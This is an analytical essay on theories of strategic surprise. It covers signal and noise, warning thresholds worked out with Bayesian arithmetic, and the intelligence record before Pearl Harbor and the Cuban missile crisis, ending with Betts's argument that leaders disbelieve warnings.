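# Signals, Noise and the Gap Between Warning and Response in Theories of Strategic Surprise

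## Strategic surprise, warning and the decision to act

A strategic surprise is an event that overturns a government's main planning assumptions and finds it unprepared. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the standard case, but the event need not be an attack. *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 primer that Cynthia Grabo based on her thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, lists the 1973 oil crisis and the Iranian revolution alongside the 1950 North Korean invasion as events that officials expected their intelligence services to foresee. In most such cases someone in the government had evidence beforehand, and theorists of strategic surprise try to explain why it did not lead to preparation.

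In the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling described surprise as "everything involved in a government's (or in an alliance's) failure to anticipate effectively" (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Surprise in this sense happens to institutions, so a government may be unprepared for an event that several officials saw coming.

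### Signals, noise and kinds of warning

A signal is evidence that points to the event that actually follows. Noise is evidence that is irrelevant or points to something else, and it competes with signals for attention. Both terms come from communications engineering. Physics Today's *Noise from nuisance to research subject* recounts that noise was first a quantity in acoustics. Researchers then extended the term to disturbances in electrical circuits that made telephone and telegraph messages hard to understand, and Claude Shannon and others brought the signal-to-noise ratio into information theory. Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, applied both terms to military surprise. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) still summarises her theory as a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

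The borrowed terms "signal" and "noise" fit intelligence a little awkwardly. Unlike the hiss on a telephone line, which carries no message, noise in intelligence is often true and well-sourced information about something else. For example, the publisher's summary on Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor* page mentions signs in 1941 of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and the southward advance did take place. Reports can also be identified as signals only in light of later events, so historians sort into signals and noise what analysts at the time had as a pile of reports.

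Strategic warning is notice that a threat exists or is growing, without details of its time, place or form. Tactical warning is notice of a particular coming event, with at least some detail about when, where or how it will happen, or who will carry it out. For example, an assessment that a terrorist group has become more able to strike inside the United States is strategic warning, while a report that the group plans to attack a particular airport in a particular week is tactical warning.

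Writers on intelligence disagree about how to separate strategic from tactical warning. Jack Davis (2003), in a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, distinguishes them by content, roughly as above. Grabo distinguishes them by timing. For her, warning is tactical when the attack is already under way or too close to call back, and strategic when it comes early enough to allow countermeasures. Johnathan Proctor (2024) reviewed the literature and consulted practitioners for *The Warning Renaissance*, and found so many conflicting usages that he wants the profession to drop both terms. His complaint is fair, but Davis's distinction holds up fairly well because a historian can check what a document specified, whereas nobody at the time knew how many days were left.

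The two kinds of warning also call for different responses. Davis compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can still install outdoor lights and better locks. He cites intelligence scholars who argue that a prepared government with no notice of a particular incident limits the damage better than an unprepared one that has notice. Grabo adds that officials who have had no strategic warning may ignore or misread tactical warning.

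### From collection to decision

A warning begins with the collection of intercepted messages, photographs, agents' reports and foreign press coverage. Collection can fail because an adversary is secretive or because a government is looking elsewhere. Grabo thinks a real shortage of data is unusual. She traces some apparent shortages to an earlier misjudgement, because an intelligence service that does not expect a threat will not point its aircraft and antennas at it. Writers who believe the decisive information was missing would dispute how unusual real shortages are. Too much information also causes problems. In a crisis, reports arrive from foreign governments, journalists, cranks and the enemy's disinformation services, and analysts cannot at first confirm or refute a large share of them.

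Analysts must then interpret the reports, usually before they have had time to read them all. They fit new information to what they already believe and are slow to abandon a view they have put in print. When they know little about a foreign leader, they tend to assume that he will reason as they would, which is known as mirror-imaging, and so to dismiss an attack as irrational. The most successful deceptions reinforce an expectation the victim already holds. Grabo also describes "false confirmation", in which two reports seem independent but have the same origin.

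A sound judgement still has to reach someone who can act on it. According to Stanford University Press's summary, ordinary bureaucracy slowed some of the evidence in 1941 and security rules suppressed other parts. Wording can do as much harm. Grabo cites studies in which people who had discussed the same evidence at length still took "probably" or "we believe" to mean quite different degrees of likelihood, and she reports considerable resistance to replacing such words with numbers. A committee may also agree on a phrase that hides how far its members differ. When warning has failed, she writes, the minority has more often than not been right. That observation covers only failures, where the prevailing view had to be wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often dissenters are right in general. Her point that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned" is harder to dispute. Proctor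 similarly defines a warning as an explicit communication intended to persuade someone and prompt a decision.

The last step depends on receptivity, a decision-maker's readiness to hear a warning and weigh it on its merits. According to Davis, other demands on officials' attention, their memory of earlier false alarms, and the cost of measures that may prove unnecessary all reduce receptivity. He uses "inconvenient warning" for cases in which officials accept at some level that the threat is real but will not bear the political and economic consequences of dealing with it. Some of this restraint is reasonable. Mobilisation is expensive, it frightens the public, and, as Grabo points out, it can provoke the strike it was meant to deter. Success is also hard to see, because a warning that is not followed by the event counts as a false alarm, and an outsider often cannot tell whether the warning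 was wrong or the response prevented the event.

A warning-response gap exists when those who receive a warning fail to act in proportion to it, and defining "in proportion" requires some arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of acting on a warning

To decide whether to respond to a possible attack, for example by sending a fleet to sea, a leader needs to know how probable the attack is and how probable it would have to be to justify the response.

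Bayes' rule answers the first of these. It gives the change in the odds on an event when a new piece of evidence comes in:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before the evidence arrived, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often the sign appears when an attack is coming, divided by how often it appears when none is. If the sign is equally common in both situations, the ratio is 1 and the sign does not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

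If the prior probability of an attack is 1 per cent, the odds are 1 to 99. A sign that appears before 80 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of the time otherwise has a likelihood ratio of 8. The posterior odds are therefore 8 to 99, a probability of about 7.5 per cent. Many people expect a much higher figure from a sign that good, but counting cases makes the result less surprising. Of 1,000 comparable weeks, 10 lead to an attack, and 8 of those show the sign. Of the other 990, 99 also show it. An attack therefore follows in 8 of the 107 weeks that show the sign.

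The action threshold is the probability of a threat above which a given response is worth its cost. Call the cost of responding C, the loss threatened L, and the share of that loss which the response averts e. A leader who does nothing faces an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of the attack. A leader who responds pays C for certain and still faces the part of the loss that the response cannot avert, p(1 − e)L. Responding is the cheaper course when C is less than peL, so the threshold is:

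p* = C/(eL)

With C = 1, L = 20 and e = 0.5, the threshold for acting is 10 per cent. A rational leader therefore waits when the probability of attack is 7.5 per cent. The attack still comes in 8 of those 107 weeks, and the government then looks negligent even though its decision was sound given what it knew.

A second sign of the same quality, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 99. The probability of attack is then about 39 per cent, well above the threshold for responding. The threshold can also change. If the response costs the leader three times as much, perhaps because it would wreck a negotiation or an election campaign, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If another version of the response halves the original cost, the threshold falls to 5 per cent and the first sign is enough to justify responding. Over the same weeks, responding to all 107 signs at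 a cost of 0.5 each comes to 53.5, while the 8 useful responses avert losses of 10 each, or 80 in all. The policy therefore averts more than it costs, even though 99 of the 107 responses meet no attack.

The simple calculation leaves out the effect of waiting for the second sign. Responses take time, so a late one averts less harm. If the delay cuts e from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. The second sign raises the probability only to 39 per cent, so the response is no longer worth making.

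The jump to 39 per cent also depends on the two signs being independent. If the second report merely repeats the first, as in Grabo's false confirmation, it would have arrived whether or not an attack was coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 7.5 per cent. Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the same troop exercise can produce both signs, so that once the first has appeared, the second follows 90 per cent of the time if an attack is coming and 60 per cent of the time if not. The second sign then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the pair together bring the probability to about 11 per cent, not the 39 per cent that an analyst who overlooked the connection would report.

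| Evidence | Probability of attack | Threshold 5% (C = 0.5) | Threshold 10% (C = 1) | Threshold 30% (C = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report yet | 1% | wait | wait | wait |
| One sign | 7.5% | respond | wait | wait |
| Two signs, partly overlapping | 11% | respond | respond | wait |
| Two independent signs | 39% | respond | respond | respond |

Real agencies seldom have figures as good as these. The Cold War *Study in Indications Methodology*, which the CIA has published, describes an early attempt to produce them. Its analysts weighted 28 possible signs, such as a burst of shelter-building or the recall of Soviet scientists from abroad, by how far each supported each of seven hypotheses. They had no earlier judgements of this kind to work from. Their weights also recorded how acceptable a hypothesis was given the sign, whereas Bayes' rule needs how likely the sign is given the hypothesis.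 Records of past forecasts would help to correct such numbers, but a chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes forecasters, inside and outside intelligence, as notoriously reluctant to record how well they perform or to publish the results. The arithmetic is best used to identify which number people disagree about.

### A model of when to sound the alarm

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, turned this reasoning into a procedure that an analyst repeats as each new signal comes in. The analyst starts from probabilities for what the adversary wants and can do, then uses each signal to update the probability of every possible state of the crisis, allowing for the credibility of its source. The model treats dependent sources as one to guard against false confirmation. The analyst then projects the crisis forward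 and compares the expected loss from raising an alert now with that from waiting for another signal. An alert that comes too late for the planned response counts as a missed alert.

Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the ten days before Pearl Harbor, using it to estimate the position of the Japanese carrier force. American listeners last heard the carriers, or thought they did, on 26 November 1941. After that the only signal was radio silence, which Blum and Paté-Cornell entered once every half-day. They put the chance of silence at 0.8 if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean away from any target, at 0.5 if they were near a target such as Oahu (the island on which Pearl Harbor lies) or Manila Bay, and at 0.2 if they were near the Japanese-held Mandate islands, where heavy radio traffic was normal. Each half-day of silence is therefore evidence, but it changes the estimate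 only slightly. US naval intelligence had taken the silence to mean that the carriers were in port.

The probabilities never become alarming. Before the silence began, the model gave Manila Bay about an 86 per cent chance of being the carriers' next target and Oahu under 10. Even on 6 December it put the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week at 2.5 per cent. Yet it recommends an alert at Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was still too small to show on the paper's graph, because an alert costs so little compared with the loss it could prevent. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a successful strike on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001. If a timely alert averts the whole loss, the threshold for acting, p* = C/(eL), is one in 100,000. The alert does not come sooner because the model discounts future costs by 1.5 per cent a day, which favours waiting until further delay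 would threaten the two days needed to respond.

The date may not be reliable. Blum and Paté-Cornell found almost no record of how much harm American commanders expected from an alert or a missed attack, and say they based their figures on their own sense of history. Grabo, writing as a practitioner, guessed that the navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if an attack had been judged even 10 per cent likely in early December. Blum and Paté-Cornell regard half of one per cent on 5 December as a significant risk. These thresholds differ greatly, and no document from 1941 shows which was right. A threshold of one in 100,000 would also keep a base on alert much of the time. The model assigns a fixed penalty to each alert and leaves out the weariness that repeated alerts produce. It also assumes that the crisis will come sooner or later, so an alert can be premature but never false.

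The more general result, that a less likely target can warrant the alert if its loss would be large enough, holds up better. But the procedure cannot detect a mistaken starting belief, so it carries the low prior for Oahu through every update. It also can raise alerts only about crises that somebody has already imagined. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore think it is better suited to tactical than to strategic warning.

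### Where the rival explanations enter

Three competing explanations of strategic surprise each concern a different part of the calculation. Wohlstetter argues that noise lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose that exercises, bluffs and unrelated deployments produce the sign 40 per cent of the time when no attack is coming, instead of 10 per cent. The ratio then falls from 8 to 2, and even two independent signs raise the probability of attack from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent.

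Writers who think the decisive information was missing hold that the government had no sign to update on, so its estimate of the chance of attack stayed at 1 per cent. The estimate may even fall. If analysts trust their collection to catch a sign that precedes 80 per cent of attacks, the absence of that sign lowers the estimate to about 0.2 per cent. An enemy who hides his preparations well can therefore make his victim more confident that no attack is coming.

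Those who blame leaders accept that the probability was high enough to justify action, and argue that leaders set their threshold for acting too high. A reluctant leader counts costs that others would not, and so might act only at a probability of 30 per cent when 10 per cent would be enough. At the extreme, officials wait for proof. Regan Copple (2024) argues in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that the traditional division of warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. The threshold C/(eL) gives no reason to wait for certainty when the potential loss is large and the cost of responding is manageable.

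The prior is not specific to any of these camps. Schelling's foreword located the danger in "a poverty of expectations", and the arithmetic supports this: a government that starts from 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent reaches only 6 per cent after two good independent signs, still short of a 10 per cent threshold. Whichever quantity explains the failure, the visible result is that the government did not act. To tell the explanations apart, historians need records of what officials knew, how likely they thought the event was, and what they believed they would lose by responding.

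## The view that the warnings of Pearl Harbor were lost in noise

Historians have better records for Pearl Harbor than for most surprise attacks. The attack on 7 December 1941 killed 2,403 men, according to a U.S. Department of Defense review, and the government had held eight inquiries into it by 1946. *West Wind Clear* (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), a history for the National Security Agency, points out that the inquiries preserved documents that the armed services would normally have destroyed.

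Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) drew on that record while Americans were still arguing over whom to blame. Some blamed negligence by the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and Lieutenant General Walter Short of the army. Others accused President Roosevelt of letting the attack happen. Wohlstetter thought that honest and intelligent people had failed for ordinary reasons and could do so again. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996) quotes her judgement that the United States had never before had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy". The picture lacked the date, the list of targets, and a sound estimate of how desperate and daring the Japanese were. She argued that noise hid the useful evidence and that people tend to notice the reports that support what they already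 expect.

### The evidence in American hands

American codebreakers could read Japan's most secret diplomatic cipher, which they called Purple. They called the intelligence from this and other Japanese diplomatic ciphers MAGIC. In November 1941 the decrypts showed that talks in Washington were failing, that Tokyo had set deadlines for them, and that Japanese embassies had orders to burn their code books. War was plainly close, but *Surprise at Pearl Harbor*, a study for the National Park Service, reports that none of the Purple messages mentioned Hawaii (Slackman, 1981). The navy's chief translator of the messages inferred from them that Japan would attack the Kra Isthmus, the narrow neck of the Malay Peninsula.

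MAGIC decrypts went to a few policymakers in Washington and to the American command in the Philippines, which, unlike the command in Hawaii, had its own decrypting machine. In Washington a messenger carried each decrypt to each reader and took it back, so nobody could compare the messages side by side. Staff analysts who might have studied the messages as a set did not know that the programme existed. The secrecy was justified, because Tokyo would have changed its ciphers if it had learned of the codebreaking, but it left busy officials to interpret the messages one at a time. When Roosevelt read the final intercept, which arrived about three hours before the attack, he remarked only that the Japanese seemed about to break off negotiations.

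The message that looks most damning today was sent in a lesser cipher. On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. Investigators later called this exchange the "bomb plot" messages, because a bomber crew would want such a plan. Washington had a translation of the request by 9 October but did not send it to Kimmel or Short. Kimmel later said the message would have alerted him.

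Intelligence officers had several reasons to think little of the request. As Slackman recounts, Tokyo was also collecting reports on shipping from its consulates in the Panama Canal Zone, San Diego, Seattle and the Philippines. American war plans would have sent the fleet to sea as soon as war began, so its peacetime berths seemed unimportant. Commander Joseph Rochefort, who ran the navy's radio intelligence unit in Hawaii, told an inquiry in January 1942 that his records held hundreds of Japanese Foreign Ministry messages that were "just trash", including reports of ships arriving and departing (quoted in Station HYPO's *Foot Notes*, 2018). That was a reasonable view of the routine reports, which would have come in whether or not Japan planned an attack, but a request for a plan of the harbour was more unusual. Nobody analysed the consular messages as a group, so nobody was well placed to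 notice the difference.

The "winds" code was a fallback in case a crisis cut Japanese diplomats off from Tokyo. Hanyok and Mowry date its instructions to 19 November. Diplomats were to listen to Japanese news broadcasts for a phrase about the weather: "east wind rain" for trouble with the United States, "north wind cloudy" for the Soviet Union and "west wind clear" for Britain. American codebreakers had read the instructions by 28 November, and listening stations began a frantic search for the phrases. But "east wind rain" would not have revealed a date, a place or who would strike first. On 5 December Washington told army intelligence in Hawaii to contact Rochefort about Tokyo's weather broadcasts. Short's staff were preoccupied with sabotage and did not take this cryptic order as a sign of an attack from outside.

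The navy's message of 27 November reached Hawaii. It began by stating that it was "to be considered a war warning" and predicted an aggressive Japanese move within days. The text in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, from OLLI at George Mason University, lists the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo. The navy ordered Kimmel to make a defensive deployment to prepare for his tasks under its war plan. He believed his fleet was already on a war footing. He did not pass the warning to the officer in charge of long-range air patrols, and the patrols did not increase.

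The War Department also told Short that day that hostile action was possible at any moment, that Japan should commit the first overt act, and that he should carry out whatever reconnaissance he judged necessary. In a separate message, army intelligence told his staff to expect subversion. Short replied that he had taken precautions against sabotage, and Washington did not correct him. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor: Who Blundered?* describes his aircraft standing "wing to wing" on the airfields on the morning of the attack, which made them easier to guard against saboteurs but also easier to bomb. Noise does not explain this episode well, because both commanders received and read the warnings. But the warnings named the wrong places or the wrong kind of danger, and each commander interpreted them to fit what he was already doing.

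Two signs appeared on the morning of the attack. At about 6.45 the destroyer USS *Ward* sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance. The captain's report went to naval officers who had dealt with many mistaken submarine sightings, and they asked for confirmation. Kimmel was still waiting for it when the bombing began at 7.55. Shortly after 7.00 two army radar operators on the north coast of Oahu detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. The lieutenant on duty at the army's information centre told them not to worry because he was expecting B-17 bombers from California, and some were approaching from roughly the same direction.

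The navy knew about the submarine and the army knew about the aircraft, but neither told the other. Together the two reports made a much stronger warning than either alone, but they gave the defenders little more than an hour. Gunners and some fighter pilots could have used that time, though the battleships could hardly have reached the open sea.

### The reports that competed with it

A list of signals gives a poor idea of what the commanders had to read. The table below, drawn from Slackman, lists some of the other reports and estimates of 1941 in the order they arrived. Admiral Harold Stark, who appears several times, was the head of the navy in Washington.

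| Date in 1941 | Recipient | Report or estimate | Where it pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Navy Department, then Kimmel | A rumour from Peru's minister in Tokyo, which Stark discounted | Pearl Harbor |
| 3 July | Kimmel | Stark predicts a Japanese attack within a month | Soviet Union |
| 16 October | Kimmel | Stark reports a strong possibility of attack | Soviet Union |
| 17 October | Kimmel | Stark doubts that Japan will attack the United States | Away from Hawaii |
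| 20 October | Short | The War Department expects no abrupt change in Japanese policy | No attack soon |
| 1 and 13 November | War Department | Army estimates of the Japanese build-up in South-East Asia | The Burma Road, in south-west China |
| 24 November | Kimmel | Stark warns of a surprise move in any direction | Philippines and Guam named |
| 27 November | Roosevelt | Stark and the army's head, General George Marshall, list possible targets | Burma Road, Thailand, Malaya, Dutch East Indies, Philippines, Soviet Far East |
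| 1 December | Navy Department | Naval intelligence estimate | Thailand, possibly the Soviet Union |
| 2 or 3 December | Short | A report predicts war between Japan and Britain | South-East Asia |

Kimmel's intelligence officer later recalled about fifty reports that Japan was preparing to invade the Soviet Union. Many sightings of Japanese convoys heading south also came in throughout November. The one report that named Pearl Harbor came ten months before the attack, too early to be believable. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto had first written down the idea of a raid only that January, and Japan did not decide on it until the autumn.

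Japan added to the confusion. Its warships usually changed their radio call signs every six months, but in 1941 they changed them on 1 November and again on 1 December, so American listeners had to identify the ships again. Shore stations in Japan broadcast false traffic to suggest that major warships were still at home. On 25 and 30 November, the US Navy's listeners in Hawaii wrongly placed a Japanese carrier division in the Marshall Islands.

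Earlier alerts had also weakened the reaction to new ones. In June 1940, for example, the War Department put the army in Hawaii on full alert against a raid from across the Pacific, and no raid came. The army and navy made matters worse by working separately. Their heads of intelligence proposed a joint board in July 1941, but bureaucratic infighting kept it from meeting until after the attack. In Hawaii alone the army had two intelligence organisations and the navy had three, and naval intelligence officers doubted the ability of their army counterparts.

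Some of the messages that would have helped had not been translated before the attack. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, reports that navy codebreakers were short of staff and gave diplomatic traffic priority over Japanese naval messages. Translators did not reach many of the naval messages until 1945, when they found evidence of preparations for war and exercises by a large carrier force. Parker believes that earlier work on these messages might have averted the disaster. That is possible, but the translators of 1945 already knew what to look for. The finding also weakens Wohlstetter's claim about how complete the intelligence picture was, and writers such as David Kahn and Ariel Levite have argued that the decisive information was missing.

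### Hindsight and the poverty of expectations

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that the evidence clearly pointed to it. Wohlstetter compared the historian to someone who reads the last page of a detective story first and then easily picks out the clues. In a passage that SKMurphy reproduces, she added that memories of the confusion fade first, which leaves the real signals "stark and preternaturally clear".

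The later history of the winds code is an example. From 1944 Captain Laurance Safford, the founder of the navy's codebreaking unit, claimed that the navy had heard the broadcast before the attack and that officials had suppressed the fact. Two inquiries in 1944 accepted that the navy had intercepted it on 4 December and concluded that it warned of an attack on Pearl Harbor, which "east wind rain" could not have done. According to Slackman, Safford was relying on notes made many months after the events, and Hanyok and Mowry found that his account changed between 1944 and 1946. The broadcast they document contained "west wind clear", the phrase for Britain, and went out some hours after the attack.

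Some lapses can be faulted without hindsight. Washington had Short's reply for more than a week, and an officer there did not need to know what would happen on 7 December to see that the reply covered only sabotage. A fair judgment of each person depends on what he could have noticed in the papers he had at the time.

In his foreword to the book, Schelling faulted American strategic analysis more than American warning. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," he wrote. "We just expected wrong." He thought planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. A possibility they have not considered seriously looks strange, so they think it unlikely and see no need to consider it seriously. If Schelling is right, a clearer stream of reports would have helped only a little, because officials would still have fitted the reports to the few dangers they had in mind.

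Taken literally, his diagnosis goes too far, because the possibility of such an attack was familiar. The fleet held exercises in 1936 on the premise of a surprise Japanese attack on Hawaii. After British carrier aircraft sank Italian warships in the harbour at Taranto in November 1940, Stark warned the Pacific Fleet to take precautions. On 31 March 1941 the chief army and navy air commanders in Hawaii wrote that the most likely and most dangerous attack on Oahu would come from the air, probably from carriers within 300 miles. One of them was Rear Admiral Patrick Bellinger, whom Kimmel did not tell of the November 1941 warning. These officers had imagined the raid but did not connect it with the crisis they faced.

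Schelling is more persuasive when he writes that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". Roosevelt had stationed the fleet at Pearl Harbor to discourage Japanese expansion, and he believed that withdrawing it would look weak. Marshall told him in May 1941 that people considered Oahu the strongest fortress in the world. On 2 December Kimmel still worried that focusing too much on defence would leave the fleet unable to take the offensive. People who thought of the fleet as a threat to Japan did not easily see that this gave Japan a reason to sink it.

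Contempt for Japan made the raid seem even less likely. Army intelligence put Japan's production of combat aircraft at 200 a month, when it was actually 426. Americans also thought Japanese pilots were poorly trained, though the carrier pilots each had about 800 hours of flying time. In the CIA article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, Northridge recalls a widespread belief that Japanese eyesight was too poor for flying. Foreign military attachés in China had watched Japanese forces perform well, but their reports did not change the stereotype. Better figures would not have been enough, though. Wohlstetter found that American and Japanese estimates of the risks Japan would face in a war were the same, but the Americans misjudged Japan's willingness to take those risks.

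### What counts as noise

A report may be a signal under one hypothesis and noise under another, so an intelligence analyst has to choose a hypothesis before separating the two. A radio engineer can build a filter to separate them because he knows what kind of signal he wants to receive. The metaphor of signal and noise obscures this difference, because it suggests that a good enough filter could work in either case.

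The convoys of November 1941, for example, were excellent evidence that Japan was about to go to war, and they agreed with the deadlines and the burning of code books reported in MAGIC. But they look like noise to an analyst asking whether Japan would raid Oahu, because they drew attention to places thousands of miles away. Washington was roughly right that war was coming, so the claim that noise drowned the signals applies mainly to the place and form of the attack.

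The Japanese convoys heading south misled American officials only because they generally believed that Japan could not mount several distant offensives at once. Each sign of a move south therefore seemed to make a raid on Hawaii less likely. They could have reasoned instead that Japan would want to cripple the American fleet before seizing South-East Asia.

The same evidence can raise or lower an analyst's estimate of the chance of a raid on Hawaii, depending on how he thinks a raid relates to a Japanese offensive in the south. To use invented figures, suppose that new sightings raise his estimate of a southern offensive from 40 to 90 per cent. If he thinks that an offensive rules out a raid, and that a raid has a 5 per cent chance without one, his estimate of a raid falls from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A second analyst makes the same estimates of an offensive, but thinks that a raid has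 a 10 per cent chance if Japan moves south and a 0.5 per cent chance if it does not. His estimate of a raid rises from 4.3 per cent to about 9 per cent.

At least one person reasoned like the second analyst. Northridge describes a university professor who told an audience on 5 December that Japan would probably attack the United States that weekend. He expected the main assault to fall on the Philippines, with a naval raid on Hawaii to delay reinforcements. The professor had lived in eastern Asia but had no access to secrets and relied on the daily press. The inference was therefore possible, but not necessarily obvious, because many people were making predictions that week and historians remember the one that came true.

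The metaphor also explains too much. Irrelevant reports precede every event, so a historian can blame noise for any surprise. The case of a government that faced plenty of noise and still learned of the danger in time can help show how much noise matters.

### The comparison with Cuba in 1962

Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, compared the months before the Cuban missile crisis with those before the Japanese attack. In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union was shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba. American officials disagreed about whether these would include missiles that could strike the United States.

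John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised the possibility on 10 August that the Soviet Union would put offensive missiles in Cuba, and repeated it to President Kennedy on 22 and 23 August. He argued that the Soviets were behind in nuclear missiles and would want to catch up. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed an anti-aircraft missile site in Cuba. McCone inferred that the Soviets had something to hide from the U-2s. Most other officials noted that Moscow had supplied the same weapon to other friendly states, and took it as a defence against invasion. As in 1941, officials interpreted the evidence according to the hypothesis they already held. An intelligence estimate of 19 September kept to the majority view that Moscow would not risk putting offensive missiles in Cuba.

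Wohlstetter concluded that Americans had twice underestimated the risks an adversary was willing to take, first with Japan's leaders and then with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Both adversaries had also underestimated how willing the United States was to respond. Expectations about what an adversary would do had not improved much since 1941, so they cannot explain why the second case ended better.

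In 1962 the Americans could check whether the warnings were right, whereas no single piece of evidence had settled the argument in 1941. A missile site takes weeks to build and stays where it is, while the Japanese carriers crossed the Pacific in under two weeks and could have turned back at any point. A U-2 photographed the missile bases in Cuba on 14 October, and analysts identified them the next day. On the day of the flight, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, denied on television that there were offensive missiles in Cuba, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis Legacies and Lessons*. Low-level flights soon brought back pictures so detailed that they made it "crystal clear" that Khrushchev had broken his promise, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*.

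The discovery also came early enough to give Kennedy time to think. He learned of the missiles on 16 October and settled on a naval blockade on 20 October. George's *Coercive Diplomacy* describes Kennedy's alternatives. Doing nothing seemed to Kennedy the worst choice, words alone might have led the Soviets to rush the missiles into service, and an air strike or invasion risked war. Kennedy later thought he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within the first 24 hours.

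Later evidence makes the success look narrower than it did in 1965. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, used newly declassified records to show that the Kennedy administration had restricted U-2 flights over Cuba for five weeks. Officials were nervous because a U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August and China had brought down another on 9 September. At a meeting on 10 September, Bundy and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, pressed for safer routes, and the planners replaced one long flight over the island with four short or offshore ones. Bad weather then delayed the flights, because the CIA cancelled any flight if it expected cloud over more than a quarter of the sky.

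Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area of western Cuba on 17 and 18 September, and the Americans took nearly a month to find it. McCone was away for much of September and did not grasp how far officials had cut back the flights until he returned. On 4 October he protested that the CIA had not covered western Cuba for over a month and could not say whether the Soviets were building an offensive force there. Officials had decided that the risk of losing an aircraft outweighed the value of the pictures, so noise had little to do with the delay.

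The government improvised its measured response, and could do so because it had found the missiles in time. Good planning does not explain the outcome. Bundy later wrote, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that he could remember nobody in September considering what to do if Moscow ignored American warnings. Kennedy had to begin "almost from a standing start".

### Plans that work without certainty

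Wohlstetter did not think that better intelligence could remove the danger. "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty," she wrote at the end of her 1962 book, and plans would have to work without it. In her 1965 article, she advised governments more specifically to state their assumptions openly and be ready to change them. She also wanted them to prepare a wider choice of responses, so that officials with ambiguous evidence would have options between ignoring it and going to war.

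A prearranged response is a measure agreed in advance, with a burden small enough to justify taking it on ambiguous evidence. This lowers the threshold for action, so a commander can take the measure without believing that an attack is likely, provided he will not regret it if the alarm proves false. Whether organisations can keep up such measures through many false alarms is a harder question, which has to be judged from the record of later alerts.

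Hawaii in 1941 also shows that an easy precaution can be the wrong one. Short's measures against sabotage took little effort and would have done no harm if nothing had happened, but they left his aircraft more exposed to bombers. Spreading the aircraft out would have protected them better from air attack but made them harder to guard on the ground. More patrols over the sea would have used up aircraft and crews that Kimmel wanted for training. Planners therefore have to weigh several possible attacks against one another, as well as the chance that none will come.

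American commanders in the Philippines had near-certain warning and still suffered a disaster. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies, the commanders did not expect an immediate air attack. They knew that Japan's large carriers were busy elsewhere, and they wrongly believed that Japanese fighters could not reach their airfields from Formosa, now Taiwan. A standing order to disperse and protect the aircraft as soon as war broke out anywhere in the Pacific would have applied whatever the commanders believed about the carriers or fighters.

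## The view that leaders had warning and did not act on it

Noise cannot explain the loss of the American aircraft in the Philippines, because the commanders there knew the war had begun. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, thinks most victims of surprise attack have also had warning, though it was less conclusive. Most major wars between 1939 and the late 1970s began with a surprise attack, and the victims usually had substantial evidence that one was coming. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argues that such attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

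### Why Betts doubted that better intelligence would help

In 1980 Betts complained that writers on surprise had three fixations. They concentrated on collecting and interpreting intelligence, although getting a political response to ample warnings is harder, a difficulty that advocates of preventive diplomacy share. They treated surprise as all or nothing, although a government may expect a war and be wrong only about the month, or have only part of its army ready. They also built theories on single cases instead of comparing several.

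Two years earlier, Betts (1978) had given three reasons in *Analysis, War, and Decision* why intelligence failures are inevitable: the evidence is ambiguous, the people who judge it are ambivalent, and the reforms that follow a failure wither as institutions return to protecting their authority and established doctrines. He also thought most proposed cures cause new problems. For example, a president who gives every faction of advisers an equal hearing strengthens the mistaken arguments as well as the sound ones, and then has to choose between experts without being an expert himself.

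Some proposed remedies for intelligence failure contradict each other, so a rule that would have helped in one crisis would have done harm in another. A US Senate committee blamed part of the intelligence failure in the 1974 Cyprus crisis on officials who paid attention to the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. Betts notes that officials made the opposite mistake in October 1973, when they disregarded alarming reports because analysts had judged war unlikely in their finished analysis.

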